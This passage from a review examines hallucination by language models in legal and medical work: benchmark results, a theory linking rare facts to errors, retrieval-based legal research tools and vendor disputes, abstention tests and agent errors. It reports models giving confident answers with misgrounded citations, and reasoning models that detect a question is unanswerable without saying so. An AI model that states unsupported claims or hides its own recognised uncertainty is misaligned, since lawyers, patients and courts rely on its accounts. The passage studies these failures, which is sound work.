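Of the three, Claude Haiku 4.5 has by far the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience and by far the highest error rate on HalluHard. Its rate on AA-Omniscience is low because it abstained from questions it couldn't answer. HalluHard asks for a long answer with citations, and Fan and colleagues found that models abstain much less in long answers than in short ones. A model with little knowledge therefore makes claims anyway, and many of them are counted as errors.

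The share of AA-Omniscience questions that a model gets right is a better guide to its HalluHard results. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 answer many more AA-Omniscience questions correctly than Claude Haiku 4.5, and they make fewer errors on HalluHard in both law and medicine. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting on AA-Omniscience but at medium on HalluHard.

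The ranking of GPT-5 and Grok 4 also reverses between tests. GPT-5 had the lower error rate on Vectara's first dataset, which tests whether a model keeps to a supplied text. On AA-Omniscience, which supplies no text, both models answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave more wrong answers because Grok 4 more often declined to answer questions it would have got wrong.

The effect of reasoning also seems to differ between tests. Several well-known reasoning models did poorly on Vectara's new dataset. On HalluHard, turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5's error rate in all four fields, although DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning versions did about equally well overall. Something other than reasoning may explain Vectara's results, because they compare different models, whereas HalluHard compares the same model with reasoning on and off.

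## How much of the error comes from facts the model never learned well?

Models make more errors about obscure facts than about famous ones, and the simplest explanation is that the obscure ones appeared too rarely in training to be learned. This probably accounts for a large share of the errors in closed-book tests of medicine and law, but not all of them. The strongest models also fail to produce many facts they have stored when asked, and in one large medical study, physicians attributed most of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning.

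### How a rare fact becomes a wrong answer

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and each time its parameters are adjusted to make the real continuation more probable. If thousands of documents give the year of a famous decision, thousands of small adjustments make the model more likely to produce that year. A trial court ruling mentioned in one document leads to only one such adjustment, which later training on other text may undo.

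The form of a fact is much easier to learn than its content. A model trained on millions of legal citations learns that a volume number comes first, then the name of the series, then a page number. It may still not have learned which numbers belong to an obscure case. When asked for that citation, it might assign a probability of about 3% to each of thirty plausible volumes. Unless it has learned to abstain, it outputs one of them, and the result looks just like a citation it has learned well.

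In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### What facts seen only once reveal

Kalai and colleagues begin with a simpler task than answering a question, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. They imagine an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and use the probabilities the model assigns to sort one from the other. They then prove that:

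error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the mix sorted wrongly) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − *δ*

A model with no information about a birthday sorts about half the mix wrongly, so the first term is close to 100%. The second term is small because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The third, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities are from how often things occur in the training text.

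The link to rare facts comes from the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training examples. Suppose the data contain ten mentions of birthdays: four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for three other people. The singleton rate is 3/10, or 30%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next mention will be of someone whose birthday has not appeared in the data.

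The three single mentions matter because they indicate how much is missing from the training data. The predicted errors fall mainly on those missing facts. A model could still memorise all three facts that it saw once.

For a singleton rate *s*, *N* training examples and at least *E* possible wrong answers to each question, Kalai and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

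If the singleton rate is 20%, there are 364 possible wrong dates, and the model is perfectly calibrated, then a model trained on 100 million examples must err at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8%. With 10,000, it is below zero, so the formula puts no useful limit on the error rate.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and that each correct answer is random, so nothing else the model has learned can help predict it. The volume number of a law report fits the second assumption well, but a drug's contraindications (the conditions that make it dangerous to take) fit less well because related drugs often share them. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether a court affirmed or reversed a decision, *E* is 1 and the formula is useless.

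The proof also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. A test that draws court cases at random covers obscure cases far more often than the training text does, so its error rate should be higher than the singleton rate suggests.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proved an earlier form of the result, which did not include questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of this earlier bound becomes vacuous when the training text is large relative to the number of possible unseen statements, unless a further assumption is made about probabilities.

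Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product, because the minimum applies to calibrated models. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, are typically calibrated. Developers then train them further to be useful assistants, and could in principle teach them to say "I don't know" when no answer has a high probability.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to teach models to abstain when unsure, because right-or-wrong marking favours a guess over an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of marking and give no credit for "I don't know", so tuning a model to score higher on them encourages it to guess. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its marking guide an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

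The paper does not test this incentive argument by training one model with penalties for errors and another without. The argument fits the wide differences on AA-Omniscience between models that guess and models that abstain. Those differences also show that developers can produce cautious models.

### Accuracy and frequency in medical text

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) provides early evidence for the first half of the explanation. The researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. Models were more accurate on questions with higher counts, across several training collections and at sizes of up to 176 billion parameters. The researchers also found evidence that the relationship was causal, and estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few such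 documents.

*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found a similar pattern for clinical jargon. Nearly all the models it tested were better at expanding terms that appeared often in their training text. Larger versions of Meta's LLaMA also handled many terms that had appeared only a few times. But there were some rare terms that a model usually got right and some common ones that it usually got wrong.

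*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) tested single medical facts and found accuracy of 41% for signs and symptoms, 55% for hormones and 65% for congenital abnormalities. The paper attributes the errors to rare terms within these categories, and measures rarity by the number of mentions in PubMed, a database of medical research. That number is only a rough guide to how often a term appears in training data, and rarity seems an incomplete explanation for signs and symptoms, many of which have everyday names.

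Famous drugs differ from obscure ones in many ways besides how often people write about them, so Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared two kinds of fact about the same drug: what it treats and who must not take it. The antibiotic ciprofloxacin, for example, is dangerous for people with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. For each of 574 drugs, the researchers took three conditions of each kind from a medical database and searched for them in the drug's Wikipedia article and 40 PubMed abstracts.

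| Source | Treated conditions named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Either | 29.0% | 15.9% |

The researchers then gave five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model (released in 2024) multiple-choice questions about such facts. From the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion), accuracy rose 18.3 percentage points on treated conditions but only 5.0 points on contraindications, where it stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing. When they supplied a passage containing the answer, the models used both kinds of fact equally well. This suggests that the models had trouble with contraindications because they lacked the facts, not because they reason badly about risk.

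The match between text and accuracy is still indirect, because Wikipedia and PubMed are only part of what Qwen2.5 learned from, and the search did not count a warning about "liver disease" as a mention of cirrhosis. All five models are also small by current standards.

Evidence about law is thinner. Dahl and colleagues found more errors on lower-court cases and on less prominent Supreme Court cases, but they measured a case's prominence, not how often it appeared in training text.

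### What a knowledge gap looks like in a test

Higher error rates on obscure items are one sign that a model never learned the facts well. Another is a wrong answer of the right type, which a reader can't detect from its style. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all three gave believable but wrong titles about algorithms or machine learning. ChatGPT's date was off by only a year.

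Models may also err towards famous answers, as when Llama 2 credited too many Supreme Court opinions to Joseph Story. In medicine, the equivalent would be describing a common disease when asked about a rare one with similar symptoms.

Outdated rules are harder to classify, because the model may have learned the old rule very well. Suppose 900 training documents give a drug's former dose and 100 give the new one. The model will tend to repeat the former dose, and training it on more text from the same period would make that error more likely. Stanford HAI describes a medical answer that failed to distinguish between types of defibrillator, although newer "biphasic" devices use lower currents than the ones they replaced.

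### Facts that models store but cannot recall

A model can make all of these errors even when it has stored the right fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models to try to separate errors on facts a model has stored from errors on facts it hasn't.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded on either task in more than half of the gradable responses. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction. One pair might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the other where Oasis played its first gig. The model had to succeed on all four questions.

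GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. The difference between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points for storage, but often more than 25 for recall. Reasoning before answering let the models recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly.

In the strongest models, then, much of what looks like missing knowledge may be knowledge the model has stored but fails to recall. Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a model needs one success out of two to show that it has stored a fact and four out of four to show that it can recall it. The 95% figure is also a poor guide to how many trial court rulings or drug contraindications a model has stored. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, and Rayeed and colleagues found only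 about one contraindication in ten in its drug articles.

### Invented terms and the failure to admit ignorance

When a model answers a question about a rare fact incorrectly, it may have failed both to learn the fact and to indicate that it lacks the answer. Questions about things that don't exist isolate the second failure, because training could not have supplied an answer.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 such items by recombining pieces of real names and terms. The medical ones include "hemophilia lymphoma" and a supposed drug called "Clutterine", and the legal ones include "contempt bonis". They kept only items that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any response that a judge model did not classify as an abstention counted as a hallucination.

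Much depended on the wording of the question. The table shows hallucination rates on a subset of about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

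Gemini 3.6 Flash explained 41.6% of the terms but accepted only 6.3% as real when asked directly whether they existed. So it explained at least 35% of the terms in one reply but did not accept them in another, which means it had some basis for doubt that it didn't use. However, asking whether a term exists hints that it may not, which could make a model more likely to reject real terms too. The most cautious models in the study, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, also abstained more often on real terms.

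Some of the invented terms make it hard to say what a good answer would be. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list because nobody had used the phrase, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. A model that explained the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole would be marked as hallucinating unless it presented this as a guess.

Jung and Gonen also compared invented terms and names with real ones that appeared no more than 15 times in the collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented items correlated at 0.78 with those on rare items and at 0.31 with those on common items. Invented terms may therefore be a useful substitute for rare ones, which are harder to write questions about. They left law out of this comparison because none of the real legal terms was rare enough.

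Reasoning models may be particularly bad at declining questions they can't answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer definitively, and found that training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers. The amount of reasoning may not be the cause. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B explained fewer of Jung and Gonen's invented terms (41.0%, down from 54.8%), although that result covers only the responses it finished.

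### The case for faulty reasoning

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) puts less weight on missing knowledge. The revised version, from November 2025, covers 11 models and seven medical tasks. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for models with specialist medical training. Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty causal or temporal reasoning, such as mistaking a symptom's cause or putting events in the wrong order.

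The general models may have done better in the first result because they knew more medicine, so the result may not mean that medical knowledge matters less than general ability. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the medical models included MedAlpaca-13B and PMC-LLaMA, both adapted from Meta's Llama family. The general models included OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0, which were newer and probably much larger, and may have learned from more medical text in total.

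A fairer test compares a specialist model with a general one of the same size. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* does this for Google's MedGemma, using physicians' ratings of answers to open medical questions. Jung and Gonen make similar comparisons using made-up terms.

| General model | Specialist model | Measure | General | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Inaccurate medical answers | 18.5% | 15.4% |
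| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Hallucination on invented medical terms | 90.1% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | BioMistral 7B | Hallucination on invented medical terms | 66.8% | 76.0% |
| Mistral 7B | SaulLM 7B | Hallucination on invented legal terms | 63.8% | 89.7% |

Specialist training helped MedGemma on both measures, but the specialist versions of Mistral did worse than the original. Such training can add knowledge while making a model more likely to answer when it should abstain. *MedVH* found a similar pattern in models that interpret medical images, where the specialist ones scored better on standard medical tasks but hallucinated more.

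*PsychiatryBench* offers some support for Kim and colleagues' view. MedGemma scored 87.4% on multiple-choice questions that depend on knowledge, one of the highest results. It scored only 81.7% on writing management plans, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%. Its medical training seems to have helped more with recalling facts than with using them.

The first version of Kim and colleagues' study used Med-HALT, a benchmark with seven tests. Three test reasoning, such as noticing that none of the options in a multiple-choice question is correct. In the other four, the model must match research papers with their titles, web addresses or PubMed identification numbers from memory. Identification numbers are arbitrary, and doctors have no reason to memorise them. A median across such different tests is weak evidence of how often missing knowledge causes errors in ordinary medical work.

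In the first version, telling a model to think step by step also reduced hallucinations. The improvement could have come from better reasoning or from better recall, because Calderon and colleagues found that thinking also helps models retrieve stored facts.

### How the physicians assigned causes

The figure of 64% to 72% depends on what the physicians examined. The first version describes an audit in which seven people with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked five models' answers about 20 published hospital cases. The models, which included GPT-4o and o1, received the case and had to put its events in order, interpret its laboratory results or suggest a diagnosis.

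The prompt contained the case, so the models needed little from memory for the first task and only general medical knowledge for the second. Knowledge gaps could therefore cause few of the errors. One task also tested chronology, so many of its errors were bound to be temporal. If the percentages in the revised version come from a similar audit, they describe how models fail when the prompt supplies the facts, and don't apply to closed-book questions.

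The annotators also disagreed a lot. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average agreement was 0.27 on the type of hallucination and 0.35 on the level of risk. After reading GPT-4o's timeline for one patient, the first annotator objected that it left out stomach surgery from six years earlier, the second that it ignored the timing of two visits to the doctor, and the third that it put findings at the wrong points. Their categories, such as an unsupported condition or an unsupported time, describe what is wrong with a statement but not why the model wrote it, which takes a further judgement to work out.

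Diagnosis, which appears to need the most reasoning, had some of the lowest hallucination rates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had none. But a model can miss the right diagnosis without inventing anything, so a low rate doesn't show that it diagnoses well. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a 2026 study in which 21 general models worked through 29 standard cases and often diagnosed them poorly.

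### Supplying the missing fact

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* lists false or outdated facts and faulty chains of reasoning as separate types of hallucination, but these labels can't show how much error each cause accounts for. A wrong dose, for example, could come from a forgotten number or from a mistake in adjusting it for the patient's kidney function. A more direct method is to give the model the relevant fact and ask again. If the error disappears, the model lacked the fact or couldn't recall it. If the error remains, the model misread the fact or reasoned badly from it.

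HalluHard's results with and without search allow a rough version of this test. Search removed about two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's errors in medicine, but only about a quarter in law. These are net changes, since search can also introduce new errors. The model also may not have found the right source every time, so the share of errors due to missing or inaccessible knowledge could be higher than either figure. That share also includes cases where the model stated the medicine or law correctly but got the reference wrong.

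## What does giving the model sources fix, and what remains?

Retrieval should help with rare facts, since a model that can look up an obscure ruling doesn't need to have memorised it. It removes most invented references, as HalluHard's results with web search showed for research papers. But in spring 2024, AI research tools from the two companies that dominate American legal research still gave false or misgrounded answers to 17% to 33% of test questions. Most of the errors that remain with retrieval involve real documents.

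### Where errors enter

A typical retrieval system chooses what to give the model by converting the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finding the passages in its database with the most similar lists. Magesh and colleagues could often suggest where an answer had gone wrong because they could see which documents each legal tool had retrieved, though not the exact passages.

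Sometimes the search misses the right document. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts while doing something immoral, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Ask Practical Law AI was asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but the tool retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. To search well, it first had to identify the legal issue, which is part of what a lawyer would want it to do.

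In other cases the search finds a document on the right subject that doesn't apply. Similar wording is a poor guide to which court a decision binds, when the rule was in force, or whether a later court rejected it. A decision that overrules an earlier one usually discusses the same facts in the same vocabulary. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars for a driver's documents as current law, and cited the case that had overturned it. Names can also lead to irrelevant results. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case written by another judge. The researchers suspect that the search matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther.

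A model may also answer from what it learned in training even when it has good documents. Ask Practical Law AI answered that courts apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court abandoned that standard in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discuss the change, and one mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. The model had probably seen the old standard far more often in training, but nobody outside the company can confirm that this caused the error.

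Finally, a model's answer can go beyond what its source supports. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in things they made in the online game *Second Life*. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running the test, so they could not pick questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on a particular court or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

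The researchers scored correctness and grounding separately. In the table, hallucinated answers are incorrect or misgrounded, incomplete answers are refusals or lack citations, and accurate answers are correct and properly supported. The last column excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool (tested March to May 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
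| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The researchers also gave the same questions to GPT-4 (the April 2024 Turbo release) without any documents, and it hallucinated on 43% of them. All three tools hallucinated less often. When they did answer, however, only Lexis+ AI was clearly more trustworthy than GPT-4, while the answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more so. Much of the reduction in those two tools' overall rates therefore comes from questions they didn't fully answer.

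Ask Practical Law AI gave so many incomplete answers because it searches only practical guides written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, while the other two tools also search cases and statutes. It refused to answer most of the false-premise questions. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the false premise, and accuracy was higher on these questions than on any other kind. Hallucination rates were slightly higher on questions about particular courts or recent changes, but hallucinations also occurred on other questions.

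Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI had kept its error rate per word but written answers as long as Westlaw's, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination. By that rough calculation, length could explain about half the gap between the two tools.

The likely causes also differed between the tools. For each tool, the table shows the share of hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. An answer could have several causes.

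| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Accepting the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them, so more documents might not have helped much.

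The sample was small, so the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for a rate of 17% and 6.5 points for 33%. Marking also involved judgement. A fourth person who independently marked 48 of the answers agreed with the original verdict 85% of the time.

### What the vendors replied

The first version of the study, from May 2024, included Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters, which owns both, objected in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the researchers had used the wrong product for this kind of research. The Stanford team replied that the company had refused several requests for access to Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers added the results within about a week, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024). Westlaw's tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical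 Law AI, but also about twice as many hallucinated ones.

Thomson Reuters then published a second reply by Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management. Dahn said the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. He wrote that the Stanford test included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

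Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compares Thomson Reuters's 90% with Stanford's accuracy figure of 42%, which probably exaggerates the disagreement. A quarter of Westlaw's answers in the Stanford test were incomplete, and Thomson Reuters did not explain how it scored such answers. If it counted them as accurate, the comparable Stanford figure would be 67%.

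Some of the remaining gap may come from the choice of questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones, and they do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. Only the companies know what their customers ask. But Magesh and colleagues also found high hallucination rates on general research questions, so unusual questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April, just after the test of its tool ended. It later promoted the study on its website in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, stressing that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI and explaining that it promises reliable linked citations, not perfect answers. The company has since softened that promise. LLRX's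 *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* found that "Trustworthy" had replaced "Hallucination-Free" in the title of a company blog post once called "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". A lawyer who had quoted the original post to a court in defence of a faulty filing was fined $3,500.

The main disagreement is over Magesh and colleagues' view that misgrounded claims may be more dangerous than invented cases. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) argues that the risk is low when the answer is right and only the reference is wrong, because a lawyer who opens the cited case will notice. Dahn is more worried about entirely wrong answers, which the cited sources do not always expose, but describes these as rare in the company's tests. Dahn also accepts that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only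 1% contained errors.

Dahn's argument depends on lawyers reading what they cite, and some don't. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. It also cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by that month. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. These figures cover general chatbots as well as legal tools, and include only errors that somebody caught. They show that misgrounded claims reach courts, but not how often lawyers miss them.

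Lawyers who do check also find such errors. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the principle in the answer. For example, when asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, the tool gave a plausible answer but cited a case that did not contain what the tool attributed to it.

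### Later tests of legal tools

The Stanford results are more than two years old, and LLRX criticises people who still use them as evidence against current products. HalluHard reuses many of the Stanford questions and is the closest to a repeat of that study, but its marking differs too much to show how much the commercial tools have improved.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested newer products in October 2025, giving 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and contained nothing incorrect. Counsel Stack scored 81%, ChatGPT and Alexi 80% each, Midpage 79% and the lawyers 71%, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

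Unlike the Stanford study, this one includes a score for lawyers. They fell short on 29% of the questions, while the AI tools had an error rate of about 20%. ChatGPT nearly tied with the specialist tools, which suggests that a legal product is not automatically more accurate than a general one.

None of the market leaders appear in the report, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the results provide little information about them. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. If vendors tend to withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will make the industry look better than it is.

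The AI products struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for specific citations, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. Publishers nevertheless advertise AI tools for comparing the law of all fifty states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes LexisNexis's claim that its tool completes in minutes a survey that used to take weeks.

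In another study, law professors compared AI answers about contract law with answers from other professors, and generally preferred the AI's. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that this design suits a study of teaching but is a poor test of reliability. A reader may well prefer a clear, thorough answer with an error to a terse, correct one. The paper also notes that tests of legal AI appear slowly, and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks.

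### Medical answers with sources

Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in medicine using SourceCheckup, their automated system for checking references. The 2025 journal version of their study covers seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

Web search helped but left many claims without support. When GPT-4o could search, about 30% of its statements had no support in its sources, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements were spread at random, a response with five statements would be fully supported only about 17% of the time (0.7^5). Slightly more than half of the responses were fully supported, so the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some responses. A doctor who found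 one unsupported statement would have good reason to check the rest of that response especially carefully.

These figures are closest to the rate of misgrounded claims in law and don't measure how often medical advice is false. Magesh and colleagues, however, also checked whether the source was the right authority to cite. A check that only compares a statement with its source would pass a claim based on another country's guideline, or a child's dose taken from a trial in adults.

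The results with search on HalluHard's guideline questions suggest that supplying guidelines and other medical sources helps a great deal. But it doesn't guarantee the lowest fabrication rate. In Zhai and colleagues' study, o1-preview had a slightly lower rate than both systems that retrieved evidence.

### When the right source is missing

If a search fails to find the right authority, a research tool should report that it found nothing suitable. Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions built from American court opinions, to test whether models do this. Each question contains a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model has to pick the missing holding from five options with similar wording.

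Demir added a sixth option, which said that none of the holdings was correct. Demir then chose 1,670 of the 5,314 questions at random and replaced the correct holding in each with a similar one from another case, so that the sixth option became the right answer. In October 2026, Demir ran the test on six small or inexpensive generative models, which write text as chatbots do, and four decision models, which return a probability for each option.

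| Model | Picked a holding when none was correct | Abstained when a correct holding was present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |

TypeSafe's Jev was the most cautious model on questions with no correct holding, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings. The other three decision models picked a holding on 41% to 61% of the questions that had no correct one.

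How often the right case is missing determines which model would put the fewest wrong citations into a brief. In Demir's test, it was missing from 31% of the questions. When it was present, Jev picked a wrong holding about 12.6% of the time and Gemini about 10.0%, going by the published accuracy figures. Overall, Jev makes fewer wrong citations than Gemini only if the right case is missing more than about a quarter of the time. The Stanford study suggests searches may fail less often than that. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, or about 8% of all its answers. But that figure leaves out failed searches that ended in a refusal or an answer that was right by luck, so the true failure rate is higher.

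Using two models together worked better than using either alone. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person for review even though the right holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A firm that considers a wrong citation much worse than an unnecessary review would probably prefer the combination. Demir knows of no study that measures how much worse a wrong citation is.

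The experiment covers only one way a source can be missing. In practice, the right case may have been overruled, may come from another state, or may not exist. Demir also used one prompt for each kind of model and ran the generative models at their lowest available reasoning settings, so larger models with more time to reason could do better. The problem also occurs in medicine, where most models in a 2026 comparison cited by Demir had trouble recognising that the correct answer to a question was missing.

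### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Newer legal tools often work as agents, which plan a task, run several searches and reason through what they find before answering. They can recover from a bad search, but each added step can also go wrong. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. Fifteen combined one of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one of three ways of organising the work. The other three were models trained for legal search.

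A judge model checked each agent's whole record of work, not only its final answer, for 27 kinds of error. These included legal errors, such as stating the wrong deadline or ignoring an exception, and process errors, such as misreading a search result or forgetting part of the request.

The judge model found at least one error in 89.0% to 98.7% of attempts, depending on the agent. The researchers had made the test very hard by keeping a multiple-choice or other closed question only if six other models had each failed it four times. The judge also checked a long record for 27 kinds of error, so it was likely to find at least one. These percentages are therefore not comparable with the Stanford hallucination rates.

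On questions with a fixed answer, an average across the agents of 68% of the attempts that reached the right answer contained an error of law, and 37% contained an error of process. The rate for errors of law ranged from 61% to 78% depending on the agent. The rate for errors of process ranged from 7% to 85%, so the choice of model and the way it organised its work made a large difference to that rate.

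An agent can correctly conclude that a client's claim is too late while using the wrong limitation period. A test that checks only the conclusion would give it full marks, but the client's lawyer has to state the period to the court and cite the rule behind it. The same error could also produce a wrong conclusion in a case with different dates. Zhou and colleagues found that such errors tend to occur together, with mistakes about deadlines appearing alongside mistakes about how to appeal 2.8 times as often as they would by chance.

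The 68% may overstate the errors users would see, since some errors may have occurred in the agent's intermediate steps without affecting the text it finally presented. The selection of questions also makes lucky answers more likely, because a model may pick the right option for the wrong reason when a question is very hard for it.

### Judging whether the authority licenses the claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter and more detailed way to mark legal answers, which is to check whether a claim has legal warrant. A claim has warrant if the authority behind it entitles a lawyer to make that claim to that court on that date. The authority must exist, support the claim, apply to the situation and still be in force. It must also have the status that the answer gives it, so an answer can't, for example, present a dissenting opinion as a binding ruling.

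Their main example is a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An answer might say yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule is real and does set a 30-day limit for appeals, but the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asked on day 40 could give up an appeal that was still possible. The same answer and citation would have been good if the opponent had been a private company.

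A test that checks only whether a citation exists and is on topic would pass the answer. The Stanford markers would have caught the error, because they counted any answer with incorrect information as hallucinated. For tests marked that carefully, the proposal would mainly change how much information the score gives and how it counts cautious answers.

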